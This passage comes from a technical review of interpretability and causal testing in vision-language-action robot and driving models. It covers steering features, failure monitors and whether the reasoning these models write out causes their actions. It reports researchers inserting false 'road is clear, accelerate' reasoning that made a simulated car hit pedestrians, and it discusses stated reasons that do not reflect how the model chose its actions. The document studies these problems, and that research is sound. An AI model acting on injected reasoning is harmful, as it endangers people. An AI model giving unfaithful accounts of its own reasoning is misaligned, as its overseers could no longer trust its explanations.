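| Suite | π0.5 | OpenVLA-OFT | X-VLA | GR00T N1.5 |
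|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 91% → 32% | 100% → 96% | 100% → 60% | 93% → 70% |
| Spatial | 91% → 55% | 92% → 58% | 98% → 48% | – |
| Goal | 93% → 6% | 98% → 12% | 94% → 10% | 97% → 0% |
| Long | 86% → 57% | – | 88% → 28% | 83% → 67% |

They conclude that language matters only when the scene is ambiguous. The Goal results fit this well, but on the Object suite π0.5 also lost about 60 percentage points and SmolVLA fell from 89% to zero. An empty instruction removes information but is also unusual input, so either could cause a failure. Success without an instruction is easier to interpret. In *LangForce* (2026), a model trained on images alone succeeded 44.6% of the time across 24 tasks, compared with 47.8% for one trained with instructions.

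A model can also respond to words without understanding them. When the researchers told π0.5 not to do a task, it did it anyway in 29 of 30 runs. In *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), GR00T N1.6 followed every instruction about position but only 5% of those about colour, because the word "red" triggered a downward movement wherever the red object was.

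Grant and colleagues report that changing the object's name had no significant effect on where π0.5's arm finished. This seems to contradict the finding that π0.5 goes to where the named object used to be, but the two results use different measures. Every task in the Object suite ends at a basket, so the arm's final position is weak evidence of which object it went for. This doesn't explain why the Goal suite gave the same result, since its tasks end in different places.

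Another experiment gives better evidence that the instruction is a cause of the robot's behavior. They replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length, and π0.5 completed the intended task in 12 of 150 runs. They then took the average difference between the activations under the real instruction and under the filler, and added it at an early layer of the vision-language model. Success rose to 113 of 150, compared with 139 for the real instruction. A random change of the same size gave 6 successes, and the change calculated for a different task gave 2.

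This edit is much less like replaying a recording, because the later layers still process the live images and the robot still has to work out its own movements. Similar edits restored the goal in four of the five VLAs. They restored only tasks that the model could already do in the same scene, so they don't show that it could apply the goal in a new one.

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, looked for the layers where particular words have their effect. They took 10,000 moments from recorded LIBERO demonstrations and altered the instruction in five ways, from replacing a word with a synonym to deleting everything. In activation patching, they run the model on the altered instruction but restore one layer's activation from the original run:

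effect of layer ℓ = error with layer ℓ restored − error with the altered instruction

The error is the distance between the model's prediction and the demonstration. Patching takes a separate run for every layer, so the study mostly used a faster gradient-based estimate and patched selected layers directly to check it. The two methods agreed closely for GR00T N1.7, with a correlation of 0.95. For π0.5 the correlation was 0.09, and the two methods gave effects with opposite signs for direction words, so the estimated effects for π0.5 are not reliable.

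GR00T N1.7 reacted most strongly to reversed direction words, such as "right" for "left", with the largest effects in its early layers. Naming an object that wasn't in the scene had almost the same effect as using a synonym for the correct object. A model that looked for the named object should react much more to an absent object than to a synonym, so this result fits the view that the scene often determines the target. Wulff and Cangelosi used only recorded data, without letting the models control a robot. A strong reaction to "right" therefore shows that the word changed the predicted movement, but the arm might not have moved right.

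### Steering speed and height

Small edits can also change how a robot moves without changing its task. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, worked with single neurons because sparse autoencoders, covered in the next section, need more training data. Each neuron in certain layers adds a fixed set of numbers to the network's activity, scaled by how active the neuron is. The researchers identified the words that each neuron's numbers make most likely, and grouped neurons whose words shared a theme, such as "slow". They then held the activity of all neurons in a group at a constant level while the robot worked.

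In simulation with OpenVLA, the "fast" groups produced movements on average 28% larger than the "slow" groups did. The effect varied widely and almost disappeared in some settings.

The experiment on a real arm used a model called π0-FAST, trained on demonstrations that varied in height or speed, with instructions that mentioned neither. Activating the "low" group of neurons gave the lowest paths over ten runs, and activating the "slow" group gave the smallest predicted movements. The "high" and "fast" groups made little difference, perhaps because the model's usual movements were already high and fast. Random groups also had little effect, and adding a word such as "low" to the instruction worked less well than activating the neurons.

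In the speed test, the arm always carried out the unaltered model's movements, while the researchers calculated what the altered versions would have done at each point. The comparison is fair because every version was tested on the same situations, but it doesn't show that an arm controlled by an altered version would complete the task slowly.

As with injection, the results show that activating these neurons is enough to change the movement. To find out whether the model uses them when it slows down by itself, Häon and colleagues would have to switch them off during a naturally slow movement and see whether it speeds up.

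### Changing the demonstrations

The experiments so far identify triggering causes inside a finished network. Chen and colleagues also tested a structuring cause, the lack of variety in the demonstrations. If an instruction always goes with nearly the same movement, a network can fit the data by memorising that movement. More demonstrations of the same kind don't help. With between a quarter and all of the original data, success after a swap stayed at least 34 percentage points below success in familiar scenes.

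They therefore added mirrored or shifted scenes in which the same instruction required a different movement. The image also has to show which movement is right. In an early attempt, they mirrored the scenes front to back. This left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image, and success in familiar scenes fell from 94% to 24%. Mirroring left to right, or adding a shift, avoided this problem.

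π0.5's success after position swaps rose from 36% to 59% with the improved scenes and a training method that paired each demonstration with its counterpart. On a real arm, when the layouts were varied but the number of demonstrations stayed at 400, success with objects in new positions rose from 3 of 40 runs to 35 of 40.

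## Naming a robot model's internal features to explain its failures

A robot arm reaches for a black bowl and closes its gripper just short of it. Its controller may have located the bowl incorrectly or started closing the gripper too early. An observer can't tell which. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce MIND, a method that examines a VLA's internal activity to distinguish such causes. MIND splits a layer's activity into parts that people can name, whereas activation injection overwrites whole layers.

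### Splitting an activation into features

At each step, a layer of a VLA produces a list of numbers for every token. A token is a patch of the camera image, a word of the instruction or a part of the coming action. In OpenVLA, each list has 4,096 numbers. A single number rarely means anything by itself, because the network represents more quantities than the list has numbers, so each number mixes several of them. Researchers call this superposition.

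A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that tries to undo the mixing. It rewrites each list x as a sum of a few features:

f(x) = ReLU(Wx + b)

αᵢ = γᵢ fᵢ(x)

x̂ = b′ + Σ αᵢuᵢ

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature i has a fixed direction uᵢ, which is a list of numbers as long as x, and a scale γᵢ. The activation αᵢ gives how strongly the feature is on, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Training adjusts W, b, b′, the directions and the scales to minimise:

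‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ αᵢ

The first term penalises an inaccurate reconstruction, the second penalises having many features on, and λ sets the balance between them. Training uses no labels for what the features should represent. For OpenVLA, Ahmed and colleagues train dictionaries of 16,384 features, of which about 50 are on for any one token. In one set of tasks, the reconstruction misses about a fifth of the variation in the activations.

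Their toy example has only six features. At a moment when the arm is still coming down towards the bowl, they have these values:

| Feature | Name | Value |
|---|---|---|
| g₁ | arm approaching the bowl | 0.8 |
| g₂ | gripper near the bowl | 0 |
| g₃ | gripper closing next | 1.2 |
| g₄ | bowl grasped | 0 |
| g₅ | bowl lifted | 0 |
| g₆ | arm going down next | 0.5 |

The features g₃ and g₆ stand for decisions, and the other four stand for states of the scene. If the gripper is about to close while the feature for being near the bowl is off, and the grasp then fails, MIND reports an early decision to close instead of a misjudged position.

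### How a feature gets its name

People usually name features by looking at the moments when they are most active. Ahmed and colleagues use a fixed rule instead. They first list the concepts, which work like hand-written predicates, and the simulator records when each one is true. Then they calculate two numbers for every pair of feature and concept:

- precision, the share of the feature's firings during which the concept is true;
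- recall, the share of the concept's occurrences during which the feature fires.

Suppose g₃ fires 100 times, and the gripper is about to close in 95 of those cases. If the gripper is about to close 400 times in all, precision is 0.95 and recall is 95/400, or about 0.24. A feature is named after a concept only if it fires at least 50 times, with a precision of at least 0.9 and a recall of at least 0.05. If several concepts qualify, the feature is named after the one with the highest recall. The test is repeated with four thresholds for what counts as firing, from any activity to 30% of the feature's maximum.

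The name must then pass again on runs that were not used to train the autoencoder or choose the name. The firings must come from at least five runs, and no run may supply more than half of them. Depending on the set of tasks, 15–31 decision features and 13–28 state features of OpenVLA kept their names on runs with new starting positions. No names held when the researchers applied the rule to single neurons or to an untrained copy of OpenVLA. Training must therefore have produced the structure that the names describe.

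The recall threshold is very low, so a feature can keep the name "gripper near the bowl" even if it is off 95% of the time that the gripper is near the bowl. The feature being on is good evidence that the gripper is near the bowl, but its being off is only weak evidence that the gripper isn't.

### General and memorised features

Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) reported a much less encouraging result in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*. They call a feature general if it responds to the same kind of event in many different runs, such as grasping an object, and memorised if it is specific to a particular run, scene or narrow version of a task. For each of two datasets, they labelled 30 features by hand and trained a classifier to sort the rest using four measures: the share of runs in which a feature fires, how often it switches on within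 a run, how long it stays on and how strong it gets.

| Model and training data | Features | Memorised |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 9,389 | 99.6% |
| π0.5, LIBERO | 7,175 | 97.4% |
| π0.5, DROID (varied real-world recordings) | 6,649 | 89.2% |

Ahmed and colleagues argue that this result depends on the method. Swann and colleagues averaged all the tokens from each step into one list of numbers before training their autoencoders, and this averaging mixes the image with the instruction. They also named features by inspection. MIND keeps the tokens separate and tests each name on new runs.

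The two sets of numbers conflict less than they seem to, because a VLA can have dozens of reusable features even if most of its features are not reusable. At most 59 of the 16,384 features in an OpenVLA dictionary kept their names, or under 0.4%. Swann and colleagues classed 42 of 9,389, or 0.45%, as general. MIND can't name a general feature if its concept is missing from the list, so the true share may be higher.

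The tests also measure different things. MIND's unseen task comes from the same LIBERO suite as the training tasks, and all the tasks in these suites share a scene, so a name could hold there and still fail in another kitchen. The classifier misses some features that are clearly general. Swann and colleagues describe one that fires at the robot's starting pose in 73% of runs but counts as memorised because it switches on only once per run. Another responds to grasping any kind of lid, but lids are too rare in the data for the classifier to count it as general. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), a later comparison of robot models, keeps the four measures, adds three more, and trains its classifier on a new set of features checked by hand.

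Some evidence suggests that averaging tokens does harm. In *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) retrain VLAs to suppress features linked to one kind of failure, which then occurred in 45.8% of runs when they chose the features from averaged tokens and 41.5% when they chose them from separate tokens. However, when Swann and colleagues kept word tokens separate but still averaged each camera image, the features were harder to interpret, and they suspect this was because they had too little data.

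Autoencoders may also make a feature look narrow. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) shows that they split a continuous quantity, such as the arm's position, among many features that each cover a small part of its range. A feature for one corner of the table would fire in few runs even if the network represents position the same way everywhere. The paper proposes features made of several numbers, so one feature can cover the whole range. Applying both tests of generality to the same features would show how much of the disagreement comes from averaging and how much from definitions.

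### Clamping a feature while the robot moves

A name shows only that a feature and a concept go together. To find out whether a decision feature affects the robot, Ahmed and colleagues clamp it, which means holding it at 1.5 times its highest recorded value while OpenVLA controls the arm. They count the steps on which the arm moves in the named direction. The 14 motion concepts they tested are seven movements spread over three sets of tasks. Five of them show the range of results:

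| Tasks | Movement | No clamp | Named feature clamped | Other features clamped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | towards +x | 25% | 100% | 25% |
| Object | up | 14% | 100% | 13% |
| Goal | turn | 14% | 92% | 14% |
| Spatial | down | 34% | 68% | 33% |
| Object | down | 35% | 54% | 20% |

Clamping one feature raised the share from at most 25% to at least 92% for 12 of the 14 concepts. Pushing the activations in a random direction by the same amount had almost no effect. In the two weaker cases, both for moving down, activating every feature with that name at once raised the share to 100%.

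These features therefore have a causal effect on the arm, and in OpenVLA that effect matches their names. But the clamp holds the features above any value they reached in the recordings, so clamping shows that a feature can produce a movement, as Häon and colleagues showed for groups of neurons, but not that it normally does.

On π0.5, clamping a feature moved the arm along the axis it was named for, but in the wrong direction. The arm normally moved towards +x on 36% of steps. This fell to 6% with the "+x" feature clamped, compared with 48% when random features were clamped. Ahmed and colleagues calculated which change in the activations would increase movement towards +x. That change pointed away from the "+x" features and from a direction fitted to labelled examples. Most of the features that pushed the arm towards +x were more closely associated with −x, but too weakly to be named for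 it. Clamping one of them moved the arm towards +x on every step, and the robot no longer completed any task.

They conclude that the name is correct and that the reversal comes from how π0.5 encodes its decisions. But the direction matters in an explanation. "The arm moved right because its move-right feature came on" would be false if turning up that feature moves the arm left. The feature may be detecting the movement instead of producing it. In the last of π0.5's refinement rounds, its action expert receives a nearly finished set of movements as input. On the real robot, copying that input accounted for 57–59% of the variation in the action expert's activity. In the first round, when the input is only noise, no feature qualified for a name.

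Features that represent a stage of the task can also affect behaviour. Swann and colleagues found a π0.5 feature that is active when the gripper is lined up above an object. When they strengthened it in three tasks, the arm hovered over the object without picking it up. Strengthening a feature for carrying made the arm skip the grasp and go straight to the destination. They also report that many features with clear meanings had weak or unpredictable effects, so researchers need to test how a feature affects behaviour even when its meaning is clear.

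### Switching features off

Researchers can test whether a robot relies on a feature by removing it. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) choose which features to remove by timing instead of by name. A program reduces the arm's path to a few key points, so that straight lines between them stay close to the real path. It groups similar points from different runs of a task into events, using the camera images, the arm's state and the time. It then ranks every feature by how sharply its activity spikes, rises or falls within five steps of an event.

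The researchers remove one feature at a time from an activation h and leave everything else in place, including whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct:

h′ = h − αᵢuᵢ

The table gives the share of tasks that the robot completed, with ranges across layers:

| Part of the model | No change | Feature that changes at events | Feature most active overall | Random feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
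| OpenVLA, last layer | 68% | 49% | 64% | 69% |
| π0.5, vision-language model | 97% | 94–96% | 94–97% | 96% |
| π0.5, action expert | 96% | 0–15% | 0% | 73–96% |

In OpenVLA, a change in a feature's activity at an event is a better sign of its importance than high activity. In π0.5's action expert, removing almost any strongly active feature makes the robot fail, so removing features can't show which ones matter for a particular event. When Jin and colleagues suppressed features chosen for an event in one task, performance on a different task fell about as much as on the original. In OpenVLA, the success rate fell by 17.8 percentage points on the original task and 17.3 on the other. The features probably serve movements that many tasks share.

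A comparison using gentler changes raises doubts about whether sparse features affect success more than other directions in the activations do. Weakening a selected feature of the action expert by 40% lowered success from 99% to 77%. An equally large change to the activations along a principal component lowered it to 79.5%, and one along a random direction lowered it to 89%. None of these changes had a clear effect in OpenVLA.

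The activity that an autoencoder misses can matter too. When Jin and colleagues replaced the activations in OpenVLA's middle layers with reconstructions that captured more than 99% of the variation, the robot completed almost no tasks. MIND doesn't change the activations while it monitors the robot, so it avoids this problem. But a list of named features may still leave out something the controller needs.

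### An alarm that splits into concepts

MIND's monitor keeps five numbers for each named feature. One records whether the feature is on now, three record how much of the last 4, 16 and 64 frames it was on, and one records how often it has recently switched on or off. If z is the list of all these numbers, the alarm score is:

s = w₀ + Σ wⱼzⱼ

The weights w come from a logistic regression that separates failing frames from successful ones. The alarm sounds when the score stays above a threshold for three frames in a row. If z̄ⱼ is the average of number j on successful frames, and s̄ is the score that these averages give, then:

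s − s̄ = Σ wⱼ(zⱼ − z̄ⱼ)

Adding up the terms for all features with the same name gives that concept's contribution. With invented weights, the failed grasp might look like this:

| Concept and measure | Usual | Now | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gripper closing next, last 4 frames | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2 | +1.0 |
| bowl grasped, last 64 frames | 0.5 | 0 | −4 | +2.0 |
| arm going down next, switching | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.5 | +0.3 |

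The contributions add up exactly to 3.3, the amount by which the score exceeds its usual level. This explains the alarm, but not necessarily the failure. The missing grasp contributes most because the robot has usually grasped the bowl by this point in successful runs. Here the robot missed the bowl because the gripper closed too soon, so the missing grasp is a result of the failure, not its cause.

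The usual measure of such an alarm is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5. Ahmed and colleagues compared their monitor with one that uses the full activations:

| Robot model and tasks | Full activations | Named features |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OpenVLA, Object | 0.91 | 0.89 |
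| OpenVLA, Goal | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| π0.5, simulated | 0.988 | 0.991 |
| π0.5, real robot, pot and lid | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| π0.5, real robot, stacking cups | 0.61 | 0.60 |

The difference between 0.991 and 0.988 is well within the margin of error. At the chosen thresholds, the monitor detected 99% of π0.5's simulated failures with 3% false alarms when it used the named features, and 95% with 6% when it used the full activations. Restricting the monitor to named features therefore reduces its accuracy little, if at all. However, the 0.991 comes from a decision-tree version of the monitor, whose score doesn't split exactly over concepts as the linear score does.

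On the real robot, neither monitor was clearly better than chance. The operator stopped each failing attempt after about two seconds, so only 9–14% of the frames in a failed run showed the failure, compared with about 65% for OpenVLA in simulation. The best alternative monitor that the researchers had specified in advance scored 0.84 with the pot and 0.70 with the cups.

When the alarm sounds, a language model turns the record of named features into a short diagnosis. For OpenVLA, 85–89% of the language model's answers about matters such as the grasp agreed with the record, but it named the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases. A simple rule applied to the same record got 16 right, so the language model was not the main problem. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the errors to the list of concepts, which doesn't cover the stages of a task that distinguish types of failure.

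### An early decision or a misjudged position

The diagnosis of the bowl example depends on the closing feature being on and the near-the-bowl feature being off. The OpenVLA clamps covered arm movements and turns, but not gripper closing. On π0.5, turning up the features named for closing would probably work against closing, as with "+x". Nobody clamped the near-the-bowl feature, so its link to the gripper's behaviour is only a correlation. The feature being off is also weak evidence, because its recall may be low.

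The naming rule also favours features that track the actual scene over features that track the controller's estimate of it. If the controller places the bowl closer than it is, a feature that tracks its estimate will fire when the gripper isn't near the bowl, and each of those firings lowers the feature's precision. MIND could then miss the misjudged position and report an early decision instead. On the real robot, features for holding the lid fired briefly in attempts that never grasped it. Ahmed and colleagues treat this as a source of wrong diagnoses, but a mistaken internal estimate would also produce such firings.

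Lee and colleagues study failures in which a robot closes its gripper on air and then carries on as if it held the object. They score each feature by its average peak activity in these failures minus its average peak activity in successes and other failures. They then retrain the VLA to weaken the five highest-scoring features, counting a feature separately for each region of the image, and to strengthen five linked to success. Across OpenVLA and π0.5, the share of runs with this behaviour fell from 55.0% to 33.5%. It fell to 36.8% even when they only weakened features.

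This is better evidence of a causal role than a correlation, but retraining changes the network's weights and so alters more than five features. Lee and colleagues do not report weakening random features for comparison.

A more direct test of the bowl failure would be to restart the failed run in the simulator just before the gripper closes and suppress the closing feature. If the arm continued to the bowl and could then grasp it, the controller had located the bowl correctly but closed the gripper too early. If the arm stopped at the same empty spot with its gripper open, the controller had probably located the bowl incorrectly.

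## Testing whether a driving model's stated reasons cause its actions

Some robot models write out their reasoning before they move, so people can read a reason instead of inferring one from the model's features. A driving model might write that it is stopping for a pedestrian, then produce a path that slows down. The sentence may have caused the car to slow, or the network may have computed the path directly from the camera images, in which case the car would have slowed without the sentence.

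*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful. For example, learning to describe road scenes could make a network better at spotting pedestrians, even if those descriptions don't affect how it drives.

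### What faithful reasoning would require

Foutter and colleagues' planner writes a description of the scene, a justification, and a manoeuvre made up of a speed label and a steering label, such as "yield" and "lane keeping". It then lists 24 positions for the car over the next six seconds. In a faithful planner, these form a chain in which each step depends only on the one before:

camera image → scene → justification → manoeuvre → path

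The test is to overwrite one step and let the later ones follow from it. If somebody replaces "lane keeping" with "turn right", the path must turn right, even if the original image led the planner to keep its lane. Let o be the image, a the path, and z₁ to z₃ the three written steps. When z′ replaces step zₖ, a faithful planner satisfies:

P(a | do(zₖ = z′), o, earlier steps) = the average of P(a | z₃) over the later steps that follow from z′

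The image o appears on the left but not on the right, so it can't influence the path except through the text.

Taken literally, this requirement rules out good driving, because there are fewer than a hundred possible pairs of labels, and "turn right" doesn't specify where the corner is or how sharply it bends. A more realistic requirement would be that the text determines which manoeuvre the car makes, while the camera guides how the car makes it.

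In real models, information can often influence the action without passing through the written reasoning. Alpamayo, a family of driving models from NVIDIA, has a separate component that generates the path. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how this component reads the language model's stored state for the images and the car's recent motion as well as for the written reasoning.

### Overwriting the text

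Foutter and colleagues consider the overwrite test impractical to use in training, but other researchers have run versions of it on models that were already trained. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues edited the reasoning of four driving models and measured how far the path moved (*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, 2026). Any new wording can change a network's output, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. They then compared the remaining effect with that of blanking the cameras.

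With Alpamayo-1.5, changing the stated decision moved the path 14–19% as much as blanking the cameras did, while deleting the text had almost no effect. The model therefore responds to the text's content but can also drive without it. Another model, AutoVLA, showed nearly the opposite pattern. On one dataset, deleting its text had 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras, while rewriting the decision had 8% and pasting in a decision from another scene had only 0.5%.

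These figures measure how far the path moved, but not whether it changed as the new text described. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in a driving simulator in *VLADriveBench*. As Alpamayo-1.5 drove along an empty road, they replaced its reasoning with text about a stopped car. This shortened the distance it planned to cover in two seconds by 0.39 metres on average, and text telling it to accelerate lengthened that distance by 0.08 metres. When they used the stopped-car text at every step, the model was 20 metres behind its normal position after 5.9 seconds.

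They then put obstacles on the simulated road and inserted text saying that the road was clear and the car should accelerate. The car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. When a stopped car filled the lane, the text had no effect. Without the inserted text, the model always stopped.

The text is therefore a cause of Alpamayo-1.5's driving, but a clear view of an obstacle can override it. Nguyen and colleagues treat the measured effect as an upper bound, because the model learned from real footage and may interpret simulated images less well. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports that contradictory instructions to brake, turn or accelerate barely changed the model's path as long as it had either camera images or its recent motion.

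A car that generates the text "the road is clear" but stops for an obstacle is unfaithful under the strict definition, though it is safer than a car that acts on that text. Giving the text more control over the car makes it easier for an error in the text to cause a crash.

### Five consistency checks

For training, Foutter and colleagues use a weaker test that needs only the finished text and path. It checks whether:

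- the scene description matches the image;
- the justification follows from the scene;
- the manoeuvre follows from the justification;
- the path carries out the manoeuvre;
- the path carries out the justification.

The last check detects a path that fits a broad label but not a specific claim, such as "the car will brake to a stop."

A faithful planner provably passes all five checks if the judge is perfect. In such a planner, each step is produced only from the previous one, so its meaning should follow from that step. The justification can affect the path only through the manoeuvre, so the justification and the path should also agree. A failed check therefore suggests that something other than the stated reasoning influenced the result.

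Passing all five checks doesn't show that the stated reasons caused the action, because a planner can generate consistent reasoning and compute its path another way. Suppose the delivery robot turns because of the yellow floor, but its stated reasoning is that a sign ahead reserves the zone for people, so it should go around. The sign is there, the conclusion follows and the robot goes around, so it passes every check, even though covering the sign would change the text but not the route.

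The stated intentions of a driving model called ORION agreed with its speed changes 74–100% of the time, depending on the situation. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted text that had accompanied braking, ORION planned to travel a shorter distance at 82% of steps. But the distance also shrank at 81% of steps when they shuffled the words, and at 90% when they just repeated the word "depicts". They conclude that ORION's text and actions agree because both respond to the same images.

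The proof that the checks are necessary also assumes that a faithful planner reasons correctly. If a planner described a pedestrian who wasn't there and braked because of that description, the description would fail the comparison with the image even though it correctly explained why the car braked. Similarly, Alpamayo-1.5 got stuck on a simulated suburban road while its text mentioned speed bumps and animals that weren't there. It didn't finish any of the four trials, but it finished every time when the researchers replaced its text with an instruction to accelerate.

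Even comparing text with a path can be difficult, because a car that moves slightly left within a lane that bends right will still end up on the right. Manalu and colleagues found that when Alpamayo-1.5 stated a move to the left or right, its path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes, compared with 187 of 202 for AutoVLA on one dataset. Some of Alpamayo's mismatches may be due to bends in the lane and not be contradictions.

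### Two versions of Alpamayo

If a model's reasoning guides its path, better reasoning should usually go with a better path. Foutter and colleagues looked for this pattern in 200 driving scenes, comparing an Alpamayo model trained only on demonstrations with a version also trained with reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether the two versions reasoned differently and whether each version's reasoning fitted the scene. The researchers separately recorded which version's path was closer to the human driver's, both sideways and along the road.

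Reinforcement learning reduced the sideways error most reliably in scenes where it also improved the model's reasoning. But the sideways error also fell in some scenes where the reasoning didn't fit the scene either before or after reinforcement learning, and in some where the reasoning was better before. When the reasoning was about equally good before and after, the error along the road fell by about the same amount whether or not the reasoning fitted the scene.

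Foutter and colleagues call the link inconclusive. They divided the 200 scenes into six groups, so some comparisons rest on few cases. If the path improves while the text stays the same, that isn't evidence of unfaithfulness either, because "slow down for the bend" can describe both good and bad braking.

Nguyen and colleagues' interventions are more informative here. Inserted text affected Alpamayo-1.5 three to five times as much as the older Alpamayo-R1. They attribute the difference to reinforcement learning, but Alpamayo-1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data.

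### Training with a critic

To train on the five checks, Foutter and colleagues built Pinocchio, a critic that estimates the probability that each check passes. They collected 40,000 examples in equal parts from four sources:

- reasoning that Google's Gemini model had written for human driving;
- the planner's own output;
- examples with one part swapped in from another scene;
- examples into which Gemini had inserted a contradiction.

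Gemini 3.1 Pro judged every check, and a much smaller model learned to reproduce its judgements.

The critic's balanced accuracy, which gives consistent and inconsistent cases equal weight, was 87% when measured against Gemini's labels on 250 held-out annotations. It ranged from 78% for whether the justification follows from the scene to 94% for whether the manoeuvre follows from the justification. Four people labelled 100 examples to test Gemini's labels. Excluding ties, Gemini agreed with the majority in 87–95% of cases, depending on the check.

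The planner then practised on about 100,000 American driving scenes, with this reward:

reward = −(path error) + Σ log pᵢ + format

The path error is the average distance in metres between the planned positions and the human driver's. pᵢ is the critic's probability that check i passes, and the format term penalises badly structured output. If all five probabilities are 0.9, their logarithms add up to −0.53. If one of them falls to 0.1, the sum becomes −2.72, so one clear contradiction carries the same penalty as 2.2 metres of path error.

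The researchers tested the planners on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, where Gemini again judged the five checks:

| Training | Path error | Passed all five checks | Scene matches image | Path carries out justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 6.12 m | 27.7% | 48.0% | 43.2% |
| Plus reward for path accuracy | 4.17 m | 43.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Plus reward for matching reference answers | 4.28 m | 57.5% | 76.9% | 64.8% |
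| Plus path accuracy and critic | 4.32 m | 61.4% | 69.2% | 71.1% |

Adding the critic raised overall consistency by 18 percentage points compared with rewarding path accuracy alone, but it also increased path error by about 4%. The gain in consistency was only 4 points compared with rewarding matches with reference answers.

Another version used a reward closer to the definition of faithfulness. It rewarded the planner when its path was more likely under its own reasoning than under reasoning for a different manoeuvre. Only 43.9% of its answers passed all five checks, but the checks measure agreement, so they don't show whether the text had more influence on the path. Foutter and colleagues report no overwrite test on any of the planners they trained. The critic made the text more consistent, but it may not have made the path depend more on the text.

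Relying on Gemini also makes the gain hard to interpret. Gemini wrote the reasoning that the planner first learned from, labelled the critic's training data and graded the final results. A planner trained with a critic that imitates Gemini's judgments should score well when Gemini grades it, even where Gemini is wrong. The human labels don't rule this out, because they cover examples collected before the planner trained with the critic. Gemini is also instructed to accept a justification that is too vague to contradict the path, so the planner could improve its score by making fewer specific claims. Having people grade the final planner's answers would help check for both problems.

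### Hazards added to real scenes

Foutter and colleagues expected faithful reasoning to help most in rare situations. They took 66 of the German scenes and had Gemini paint a hazard into each, such as a fire, a vehicle driving the wrong way or a fallen cyclist. Gemini then compared each model's answers with and without the hazard. The table counts only full marks:

| Model | Reasoning responds | Path responds | Both respond consistently |
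|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the critic | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |
| Trained for path accuracy | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |

The best model responded consistently in 5 of 66 scenes (7.6%), compared with 3 of 65 (4.6%) for Alpamayo-1.5. Foutter and colleagues describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is only two scenes. If the two models were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur about 70% of the time (p ≈ 0.72 in Fisher's exact test, treating the two sets of scenes as independent). Even the best model failed to respond consistently in more than 90% of scenes.

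The path results are somewhat stronger, with the path responding in 21 scenes against 10 for Alpamayo-1.5. But Alpamayo-1.5 is a different model with different training, so the critic may not have caused any of the difference. The fairer comparison is with the same planner trained for path accuracy, whose path responded in 16 scenes.

The critic-trained planner's path responded in 21 scenes, but its reasoning responded in only 12, so in at least nine scenes the path got full marks and the reasoning did not. Some of those answers may have mentioned the hazard vaguely, but one would expect this pattern if the image also affected the path without going through the text. Painting a harmless object into the same scenes would show how often the path changes without a hazard.

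In all of these tests, the models planned a path but never drove it. Small errors can add up once a car acts on its own plans. In Nguyen and colleagues' simulator, the error grew from 0.39 metres to 20 metres. Foutter and colleagues call closed-loop testing, in which each action affects what the model sees next, an important next step.

### Making a robot arm carry out its plan

A robot arm can write the right plan and still do something else, such as planning to pick up the soup and then grasping the cream cheese. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, try to prevent this while the robot is running, without retraining it. They use a version of the VLA π0 that writes its next step before it moves. Their method works as follows:

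1. The model writes a step, such as picking up the soup.
2. It generates ten different sequences of actions for that step.
3. A simulator plays out each sequence until the model is ready to write another step.
4. GPT-4o, a general vision-language model, compares images of the result with the written step.
5. The robot carries out the first sequence that GPT-4o approves.

The table gives success rates in simulation for models trained on the largest dataset:

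| Test | No written reasoning | Written reasoning | Reasoning and check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 85% | 89% | 97% |
| Reworded instructions | 73% | 86% | 95% |
| New combinations of familiar steps | 16% | 38% | 53% |
| New background and camera angle | 28% | 25% | 45% |

The check can't help if none of the ten sequences is good. With the smallest training dataset, the success rate on new combinations was 16% with the check and 18% without it.

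Wu and colleagues call a robot faithful if its actions achieve what its text describes, which resembles Foutter and colleagues' check that the path carries out the manoeuvre. A network whose actions didn't depend on its text could meet this standard with the help of the filter. If it picked up the soup in only 20% of independent attempts, at least one attempt in ten would succeed 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

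The filter can still make the text a cause of the robot's action. If someone changed the written step from soup to butter, GPT-4o should reject the sequences that pick up soup, even if the network proposed the same ten sequences as before. The whole robot could then pass an overwrite test that its network alone would fail. Wu and colleagues don't report trying this, and a pass would show only that the plan affects the action, not why the network wrote that plan.

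The method also depends on an accurate forecast. In these tests, the same simulator predicted the results and served as the robot's environment. A real robot would need a learned world model or a detailed digital copy of its surroundings. GPT-4o sometimes misjudged whether the gripper was touching an object, or made mistakes when one object hid another.

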